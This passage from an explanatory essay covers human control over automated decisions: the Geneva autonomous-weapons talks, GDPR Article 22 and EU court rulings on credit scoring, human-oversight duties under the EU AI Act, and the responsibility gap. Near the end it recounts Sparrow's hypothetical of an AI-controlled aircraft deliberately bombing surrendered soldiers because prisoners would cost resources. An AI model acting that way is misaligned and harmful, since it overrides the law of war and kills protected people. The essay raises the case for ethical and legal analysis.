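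Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard beyond the existing law of war. She added that they do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate said afterwards that human control matters for compliance but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. The ICRC also denies that control over effects is a new rule, but it concludes that armies are already bound by everything the rule involves. Although Turkey and the ICRC agree that the text changes nothing, they could still give an officer different answers about whether the major's munition needs a link.

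### Which reasons are left

Legal compliance is the reason that survived most clearly, but whether it is contingent depends on how one reads it. If human control is a means of preventing unlawful attacks, the reason no longer applies once a machine commits fewer of them than officers do. Britain's delegate instead argued that the law is addressed to people, who have to make certain judgments about an attack's expected effects, and that measures of control put those judgments into practice. On that view, a machine can't take over the duty, however accurate it is, though the person might still discharge it entirely before launch.

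The chair also listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements. States have long accepted responsibility as a reason for human control, and better machines would not obviously weaken that reason. Fox Business reported that experts in Geneva agreed in 2018 on a possible principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the same idea in the March draft but insisted that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful control over the weapon. Several states that accept the principle reject that inference.

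The Geneva text now offers less protection against error. It still includes legal reviews and measures to reduce risk, but it no longer includes terms such as "reliability" that engineers could have tested a weapon against. Armies will still test their weapons, and the American directive requires testing, but other governments will have less in the Geneva text to cite if they think the testing was poor.

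The ethical reason was the only one removed by name. In 2019 the group had affirmed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that by January 2026 the chair was separating ethical from legal obligations in the draft. In the September draft, the chain of command was meant to let a human assess an attack against both the law and ethical considerations. With the ethical considerations removed, an officer may still call off an attack she thinks lawful but wrong, perhaps because the target is a barracks of exhausted conscripts about to be sent home, but the text no longer supports her doing so.

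Some governments still hold the ethical view. Panama's delegate spoke of a moral red line in the same debate, and Austria's said a week later that humans must always remain in control. These governments could put their reasons on record, but the parties decided by consensus, so the text had to be one that every party could sign, including those that think the law of war is enough.

### The Review Conference

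The parties to the convention then met for their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organisation, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a large military power, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 states favoured binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Under the consensus rule, any one of those three could have blocked it.

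The compromise was the two-year mandate for the group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and Turkey had stated on the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The mandate does not oblige either country to change its position by 2028.

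Until then, the major's obligations come from the existing law of war and her own government's policy. If she is American, that policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change without approval from the states meeting in Geneva. An AFP overview that Gulf News published just before the conference still used the 2012 wording of the American standard.

The Geneva definition also leaves out a large part of modern targeting. It covers weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, but not software that proposes targets for people to approve, even if they approve each one within seconds. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that this made the agenda "very narrow". His example was the war against Iran in 2026, in which American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day.

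## The legal right not to be subject to solely automated decisions

Unlike the Geneva definition, European law on civilian decisions already covers some software that leaves the last step to a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if a bank receives the score and sends the letter of refusal. The court was applying Article 22 of the GDPR, which descends from a French law passed in the 1970s after a scandal over government files.

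### The Tricot commission and the French law of 1978

In early 1974 the French press reported on SAFARI, a government project that would have used a single number to identify each person across all public files. After an outcry, the prime minister forbade ministries to link their files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975), usually called the Tricot commission after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot, signed its report on 27 June 1975. Weizenbaum's book came out the following year, so it can't have prompted the report, though some of their ideas are very similar.

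The commission found few cases in which computers had harmed anyone's freedom. It worried more about their reputation for never making mistakes. A computer cannot be surprised, so it will process false or slanted data like any other data, and the people who use it will usually have an interest in invoking its authority. The commission accepted that computers could inform a decision, provided that a person really exercised judgment before making it. It called relying on them entirely to assess human situations a "démission", a word for resigning a post or giving up a duty. It made an exception for decisions that have to be automatic anyway. Elsewhere it treated payroll programs, which apply precise rules to plain facts, as little threat.

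One of the commission's examples was a tribunal whose judgments higher courts often overturn. It looks bad in a statistical table, but it may have been proposing a reading of the law that those courts will adopt later. The commission therefore wanted a person to examine such figures seriously before anyone acted on them. This reason depends on the limits of the program, since a better one might learn to tell a bad tribunal from one whose reading higher courts will later adopt.

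The commission also had a concern that would grow as the machines improved. Its study group on bank files had noticed that banks were tracking bad customers more and more efficiently, and wondered whether the system should keep some slack to give them a second chance. A perfectly accurate record doesn't help a forty-year-old woman who defaulted on a loan at twenty-two. A human reviewer would help her only if the bank allowed the reviewer to overlook the default.

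The commission also imagined the head of a firm being refused credit because of a program he knew nothing about, which used data he could not check. Its remedy was to let people see and dispute computer output. It wanted organisations to keep the data and a record of the processing steps. It also wanted the builders of models used for major decisions to disclose their sources and reasoning, because the official nominally in charge could challenge them only with common sense. But its closing list of proposals contains no ban on automated decisions. The commission explained that it had drafted few substantive rules because it preferred procedures that would make people reflect and debate.

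The French government's bill of August 1976 contained the first version of the ban. Another bill, under consideration in the Sénat in October 1977, included a warning that relying on computers alone could produce a stereotyped image of a person, contrary to what he really was. Parliament adopted the final text, Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), on 21 December 1977, and it became law in January 1978. Article 2 prohibits courts from basing any decision that involves assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of that kind may not be based solely on such processing.

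A judge therefore could not rely on a computer profile at all, whereas a prefect or a bank could use one as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. The rule for judges comes closer to Weizenbaum's position than anything else in these laws, because no safeguards would make the profile acceptable. But it covers only profiles and personalities, so it might not have stopped a judge from setting sentences from a fixed table, which Weizenbaum would also have opposed.

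Article 3, which came directly from the commission's concerns, gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law took full effect on 1 January 1980, according to *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (1980), the first report of CNIL, the authority that the law created to enforce it.

### Two explanations for Article 15

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data-protection directive, which member states would have to write into their own laws. The draft followed the French wording on administrative and private decisions but left out the sentence about courts. The Commission explained that the provision protected people's interest in taking part in decisions important to them. It feared that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no chance to influence the result.

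When the Commission amended its draft in 1992, it gave a different reason. It wrote that the output of sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. Weizenbaum had feared that officials would hide behind the machine's output, and the Tricot commission's word "démission" expresses much the same thought.

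The reasons call for different arrangements. An applicant can take part in a decision only if she knows that somebody is making it and can speak to that person. An official can avoid abdicating responsibility without hearing from her, by reading the file closely and overruling the computer when the file justifies it. If the software were perfect, an applicant would still have an interest in taking part, but an official could hardly give the software too much weight. The word "responsibilities" may imply a duty that stays with the official however good the software is, but the Commission did not say so.

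The directive became law in 1995 with the rule in Article 15. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) explained in *Minding the machine* that the article applied only if there was a decision, it had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and it rested solely on automated processing. That processing also had to be meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The article required states to grant people a right against such decisions but did not directly forbid them, so each person had to find out about the right and use it.

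The right also had exceptions. A company could let a computer decide whether to enter into a contract if the computer granted the customer's request, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the customer to put her point of view. A law could authorise other automated decisions if it included safeguards. A borrower whom the computer refused might therefore get only an address where she could send her point of view.

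In *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of technology law at Georgetown University, thought the exceptions had significantly weakened the right. She also objected to the right itself. If one person can step outside a system that processes everyone else, the system no longer treats people equally, and the benefit may go to those who have always received favourable treatment. A bank manager who can make exceptions may make most of them for people like himself. The Tricot commission's hope for a second chance depends on managers using that freedom for the customers with the worst records.

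### Europe and the United States

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compared how Europe and the United States came to regulate automation. In her account, European countries developed a right to a human in the loop to protect the dignity of the person whose data a computer processes. American law encouraged full automation to establish that a process was fair and objective.

American credit rules fit her description. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lets a lender use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age does not count against elderly applicants. A loan officer who judges applicants case by case may not use age so directly. The regulators trusted a tested formula more than an officer who might dislike lending to the young. A refused applicant has a right to the main reasons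 for the refusal, but no right to have a person consider the case.

Jones found the same trust in machines in American privacy law. Courts have generally held that the police have not searched anything until a human is exposed to the information, so a computer that reads everyone's messages may be less of a legal problem than an officer who reads a single message. But American law is not consistent, and Jones's examples include telephone marketing rules that treat automated calls as more invasive than calls from people.

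The role of dignity in the history of the European rule is partly her interpretation, because the explanations of 1990 and 1992 refer to influence and responsibility. Her reading is reasonable, since an institution that judges a man by his data shadow and gives him no say treats him rather like an object. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, similarly trace the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to constitutional values. A legislator could still vote for those rules solely because software makes mistakes.

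### Article 22 and the loan for the van

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 applies to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A book chapter, *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argues that Article 22 appears to protect people better than the directive's Article 15 did, but raises doubts about the improvement.

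To use Article 22, the woman who wanted a loan for a van must first show that there was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but a refusal clearly counts. If the program had only put her file at the bottom of a pile, the bank could have argued that nobody had decided anything yet.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, and this one did, because nobody at the bank looked at her file. The refusal may not have had a legal effect, since she had no right to a loan. But a similarly significant effect is enough, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

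The EU's national data-protection regulators interpreted these words in Groupe de travail « Article 29 »'s *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2017). An effect is similarly significant if, for instance, it lasts a long time or shuts someone out of something important, such as a job or a course of study. Targeted advertising usually doesn't qualify, but it might if a company kept showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone it knew was in financial difficulty.

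The applicant's business structure also matters, because the GDPR protects individuals. If she had set up a company and the company had applied, the refusal might fall outside Article 22. The Tricot commission had wanted to protect firms as well, and its example of the head of a firm helped to inspire the law, but the law might not protect him.

If Article 22 applies, the bank can still rely on an exception. It may automate a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, one that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or one to which she has explicitly consented. The bank will probably claim the contract exception, but the regulators read "necessary" strictly and do not accept automation if the bank could use an effective and less intrusive method. A bank with fifty applications a week will find this test harder to meet than one with fifty thousand. Consent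 is also hard to rely on, because she must be free to refuse, and if she needs the van she may agree to whatever the bank asks.

If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. If the program marked her down because of payments to a clinic, the contract exception would not be enough, and the bank would normally need her explicit consent.

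A program may therefore decide a bank customer's case on its own only where an exception applies. If it refuses her, a human becomes involved only if she complains, so most of what people call a right to a human decision is, for her, a right to appeal to a human afterwards. An appeal can correct an error and gives her a chance to speak, but only to somebody who already knows the program's answer. Ideally, the participation that the European Commission described in 1990 would begin earlier.

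### Authority and competence

The bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each refusal. But under the regulators' guidelines, an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and a decision is still solely automated if somebody routinely applies the program's results without actually influencing them. Oversight must be meaningful, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

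A clerk who confirms four hundred refusals a day fails this test even if his contract allows him to overturn every one, because he has no time to consider the data and may not know what the score is based on. A credit officer would pass if they examined twenty files a day, could see the program's inputs and sometimes lent against its advice.

Some reviewers fall between them and are harder to classify. An officer might examine every file properly and agree with the program each time because the program is very good. Her record would look the same as the clerk's, so a regulator would have to look at how she works, for instance how long she spends on a file and whether she ever asks an applicant for more information.

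In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged such a process in a case against Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on Article 22. The court looked at what the employees had contributed, and Uber was in the best position to show this because it knew how the reviews worked.

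If the bank appoints a reviewer who only just meets this test, its refusals are no longer solely automated and the safeguards of Article 22 no longer apply. The applicant then has no right under the article to contest the decision or have somebody else look at it. She may be worse off than a customer refused by the program alone, who can demand a fresh review. Crootof and colleagues describe a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's failings by adding a human, and here adding one can also take away the applicant's right to appeal under the article.

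### When the score is the decision

Banks often buy credit scores from agencies such as SCHUFA, Germany's largest, whose scores predict how likely a person is to repay. In 2014, under the older law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its formula secret. The court reasoned that if a human still made the final choice, the score only helped prepare the decision.

The case that changed this began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant whom SCHUFA had scored badly. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the result and the general method, but said the weights were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions. When the data-protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, she sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

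The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges thought a narrower reading would leave a gap in the protection, because the lender would have to give the applicant an explanation without knowing how the score worked, and the agency that did know would have no duty to explain it to her.

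The court also settled a long dispute by ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, not a right that people must invoke. A company that breaks it is therefore at fault even if no applicant complains. This matters because few people who receive a refusal know whether a program made the decision.

After this ruling, a loan officer's signature does not necessarily take a credit score outside Article 22. If lenders refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, the score itself counts as the decision, even when an officer signs the refusal. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. If officers read the files of applicants with poor scores and lent to half of them, the agency would have a good argument that it had only advised.

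If the agency made the decision, as the ruling allows, the safeguards apply to the agency, and the applicant can demand that one of its employees intervene. That employee may correct the score but can't grant the loan, so the applicant may also have to persuade the loan officer, who has no power to change the score.

### An explanation she can use

The other main ruling concerns the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was good, which did not fit the refusal.

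On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in her case that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For the van loan, the bank or the agency might tell the applicant that she would have passed without the two late payments in March.

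If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. This partly answers SCHUFA's 2014 argument, because a claim of secrecy alone no longer settles the matter.

An explanation of this sort helps her find a mistake, such as late payments that belong to someone with the same name, and tells her what to contest. It may help her less if the data are correct. She learns that she was refused the loan because of late payments in March, but she may still want to tell somebody that she spent March in hospital. The program cannot consider this if its designers provided no way to enter it, so she needs the human intervention that Article 22 provides, from someone with the authority to take her hospital stay into account.

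### The law in late 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. Companies may now make most kinds of significant decision by solely automated means, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

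For the applicant and her bank, the British change makes little difference, because a bank in the EU would usually claim the contract exception and offer her an appeal anyway. It matters more for a credit agency, which has no contract with her. In the EU the agency may struggle to find an exception that covers its score, but in Britain it doesn't need one. The SCHUFA ruling also doesn't bind British courts, which may take account of it but could decide that a score is only advice.

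The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. That would remove the regulators' strongest objection to the bank with fifty applications a week. The safeguards would remain, so she could still appeal. As of late 2026 this is only a proposal, and the 2018 wording is still the law.

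The change would make it harder to say that European law has a categorical objection to automated decisions. If a bank may use a program simply because it prefers to, the law no longer requires a special justification for letting the program decide. The person would keep only a claim to a hearing after the fact, which could still rest on dignity or on the chance of error.

US law is moving towards the European idea. Huq (2020), who argues against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision*, noted the trend, especially in criminal justice, and complained that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. California has since come closer than most to doing so. Its privacy regulations set rules, binding from January 2027, for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including those about lending, housing and employment. People can generally opt out, although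 a business can often offer an appeal to a human instead. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, which is very close to the European regulators' test.

In September 2026 California also enacted a law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. He objected that its notification duties were too broad and would have covered even harmless tools. A ban of this kind is easy to apply when a delivery company's app locks a driver out overnight, but harder when a manager receives a list of forty names on a Friday afternoon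 and confirms them all by five o'clock. Under the test in the privacy regulations, the manager would not count as involved unless he had looked at something besides the list.

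## The legal duty to supervise high-risk systems

If the manager with forty names worked in the EU, the software that picked them would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, even if he read every file carefully. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists systems that support dismissal decisions among the typical examples. The Act's oversight duties for the software's maker and the employer don't depend on a worker's complaint. They don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

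### What the maker must build

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body has to assess, as with some medical devices and lifts. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list covers areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education, policing, migration and the courts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

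The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

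The provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard or reverse its output
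- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The second item is weaker than it may look, because an overseer can know that people trust computers too much and still accept the next result. A provider might also claim to have met the requirement with an on-screen warning.

Article 14 gives overseers these powers but generally doesn't require anyone to use them before a result takes effect, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a fan to a list of banned supporters. The stewards may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

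The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government can therefore drop the second check where a false match might lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 limits this a little by forbidding police who search recorded footage for a suspect to take decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

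### What the user must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Deployers remain free to organise their staff and resources.

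A more general training duty has applied to all providers and deployers since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter wording on overseers in Article 26 is unchanged, according to EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

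### A safety rule for products

*prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains that the AI Act regulates AI through the EU's existing product-safety system. Under that system, a lift manufacturer, for example, has to assess the dangers, document the design and fit the safety equipment before selling the lift. Passengers benefit without having to claim anything, but they have no right to demand an attendant.

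The oversight duty works in much the same way, but unlike the GDPR right, it also covers systems that only advise. Article 14 singles out these systems as a particular concern for automation bias. If a bank has a competent officer properly consider every credit score, it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but its scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act.

Anyone who believes that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a supervisory authority. For most Annex III systems, a person who suffers a serious adverse decision based on the system can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role. But Article 14 does not entitle anyone to have a human look at their case.

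The case for the duty depends mainly on how risky these systems are, since its stated aim is to reduce risk. A provider whose system rarely fails can justify lighter oversight, but not none, because Article 14 has no exemption for excellent systems. But Article 14 also mentions fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with human dignity. Someone who thinks that being judged by a machine offends dignity could call this a risk that accuracy does not reduce. A supervisor whom the person being judged never meets might not reduce it either.

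### A tool that ranks CVs

If a warehouse operator buys software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, having a recruiter choose whom to interview does not stop the software from being classed as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a reviewer does not change the purpose or area of the system's intended use. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, but according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, it does not exempt those that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

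The company therefore has to include oversight measures in its design file. Suppose its tests show that the tool ranks people too low if their qualifications come from outside the EU or their CV is a scanned image, and the company can't fully correct this. It then needs oversight for the remaining risk. It could have the tool show which lines of a CV raised or lowered the ranking, flag files it could barely read, and let the recruiter move anyone up or down. Stopping the tool safely might mean listing the applications in the order they arrived. Some measures depend on the employer, so the instructions might tell a recruiter to read fifty randomly chosen low-ranked CVs in each hiring round. The company then certifies its own compliance, because among the Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

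The warehouse operator puts a recruiter in charge of overseeing the tool. It trains her, gives her time to read the fifty CVs and allows her to ignore the ranking. It also has to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and check that any data it supplies, such as past hiring records, is relevant and representative enough for the task. If it puts its own brand on the tool, it becomes a provider and takes on the maker's duties too. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that creates its own AI agent to sift CVs can also become a provider.

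On the first Monday the recruiter reads the top hundred CVs and invites sixty people. An experienced forklift driver with a Moroccan licence is ranked 2,140th. If her CV is among the fifty in the sample, the recruiter can move her up. If the recruiter keeps finding such cases, the employer may have to report the problem and stop using the tool. If her CV is not in the sample, nobody reads it, and the company and the employer may still both have complied with the Act.

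The driver can't use Article 14 or Article 26 to make someone read her CV. She might have a claim under the GDPR if the ranking in effect decided her application, following the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

### Dates, standards and guidance

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Union's main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready.

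Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If the company lawfully sells the first copy of its CV tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that model only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. Until then, the company can keep selling identical copies, and the warehouse operator has no duties under Article 26. If the company designed the tool for public authorities, the company and those authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for years, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

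The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where existing product law protects people equally well.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that the Commission had published the reference to the first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management. The standard on human oversight was still a draft in the summer and autumn. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's listing of the draft, gives a comment period from August until 7 October 2026. According to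 DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector. The warehouse operator is therefore unlikely to learn from it how many CVs a recruiter should read.

The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline and on 19 May released draft guidelines to help organisations determine whether a system is high-risk. In November Legal 500 still described them as a draft. The Omnibus requires further guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, but sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14.

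### Canada and the Council of Europe

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, goes further than Article 14 for some decisions. It binds federal departments, so it would not cover the warehouse. A department fills in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects on people are serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision, whereas an overseer under Article 14 only has to be able to reverse the result. The Canadian rule does not prevent the official from deciding quickly.

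The questionnaire also awards points for safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points has its impact score reduced by 15%. A system just above the threshold for the third level could therefore drop to the second, where the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. This makes sense if the human is there to reduce risk and other safeguards have already reduced it, but less sense if people are owed a human decision.

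The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must adopt oversight requirements suited to the context and the risks, but each state decides who should oversee what. The convention comes closer to a personal right where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, because the state must then ensure that the person has effective procedural safeguards, in line with the applicable law. Neither the convention nor the AI Act would cover the major's munition, because the convention excludes national defence and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

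### What counts as effective

Article 14 does not define effective oversight. Crootof and colleagues treated the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate people who work with machines. Article 26 has since largely resolved one of their complaints, that users only had to follow the provider's instructions, by making users appoint trained people with authority. Crootof and colleagues also noted that the draft did not require users to avoid overloading the overseer or to plan her work to prevent excessive fatigue. Article 26 addresses these points only by requiring "necessary support".

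Formal authority to overrule a system may not help much either. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult a program before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the program, Appriss, insists its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. Yet a doctor who overrules a high risk score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so she has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. The warehouse recruiter would face a milder version of this problem if her manager judged her by how quickly she filled vacancies.

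Crootof and colleagues also doubted that anyone could verify whether overseers achieve the Act's goals. A railway regulator can count deaths, but competent recruiters may disagree about whether the forklift driver's ranking was discriminatory. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance testing will be a major task for companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems. An inspector could easily confirm that the stop button works and that the recruiter attended a course. To find out whether the recruiter's oversight works, the inspector might have to plant wrongly ranked CVs, count how many the recruiter finds, and repeat the test whenever the tool or the staff changes. Article 14 does not specify whether such a test is necessary or how many errors the recruiter may miss.

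Ben Green, whose count of American oversight policies Crootof and colleagues cite, proposes that governments first consider whether an algorithm suits the task at all. He also proposes shifting oversight from individuals to institutions. For a public employer, that might mean justifying the CV tool before buying it and publishing its results, so that the recruiter's sample of fifty is no longer the main protection.

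Crootof and colleagues thought that giving the overseer so many powers could overload her and set her up for blame if the system failed. They also objected that dividing duties between providers and users left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together, and the final Act keeps that division. If the forklift driver complains, the software company can point to its instructions and the warehouse operator to the recruiter's training certificate. The recruiter had the authority to open file 2,140, but it was one of 2,850 CVs, and she was not expected to read them all.

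## Responsibility: who answers for a machine's decision

An investigator with the records of both the software company and the warehouse operator might still find somebody at fault for the forklift driver's low ranking. Some philosophers think machines also cause harms for which nobody is to blame, however complete the records. If they are right, the need for somebody to answer for such harms could be a reason to involve humans in air strikes, loan refusals and hiring.

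### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004). His first premise is that we can justly hold someone responsible for a result only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts, decided freely and had suitable alternatives.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control of it. The manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

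The second premise is that no manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning while people use it. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The building's staff did not tell the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have eliminated every error without stopping the learning, because the system learns by trial and error.

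Matthias thought it was often impossible for a person to watch the machine and step in. In one of his examples, a program that runs 16 lifts in a 90-storey tower reacts too quickly and weighs too many variables for a person to follow. Another program looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and would not be needed if one were there to check its results. He concluded that people will not give up such machines, so morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

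Matthias's argument is weakest on what the manufacturer knows. The manufacturer can predict that the lift will sometimes strand somebody, even if it can't predict whom or when, and it could add a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. Matthias dismissed statistical predictions in a footnote because they do not guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. But people often hold others responsible for risks known only as statistics. If a drug company knows its pill will give one patient in ten thousand a stroke, it has to answer for selling the pill even though it can't tell which patient will be harmed.

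The cancer program also shows that a person can make the important choice in advance. Its designers chose to let it raise more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. If a false alarm frightened a healthy patient, the hospital could explain who made that choice and why, even if nobody deserved blame for it.

### The soldiers who had surrendered

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or mistook them for fighters. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

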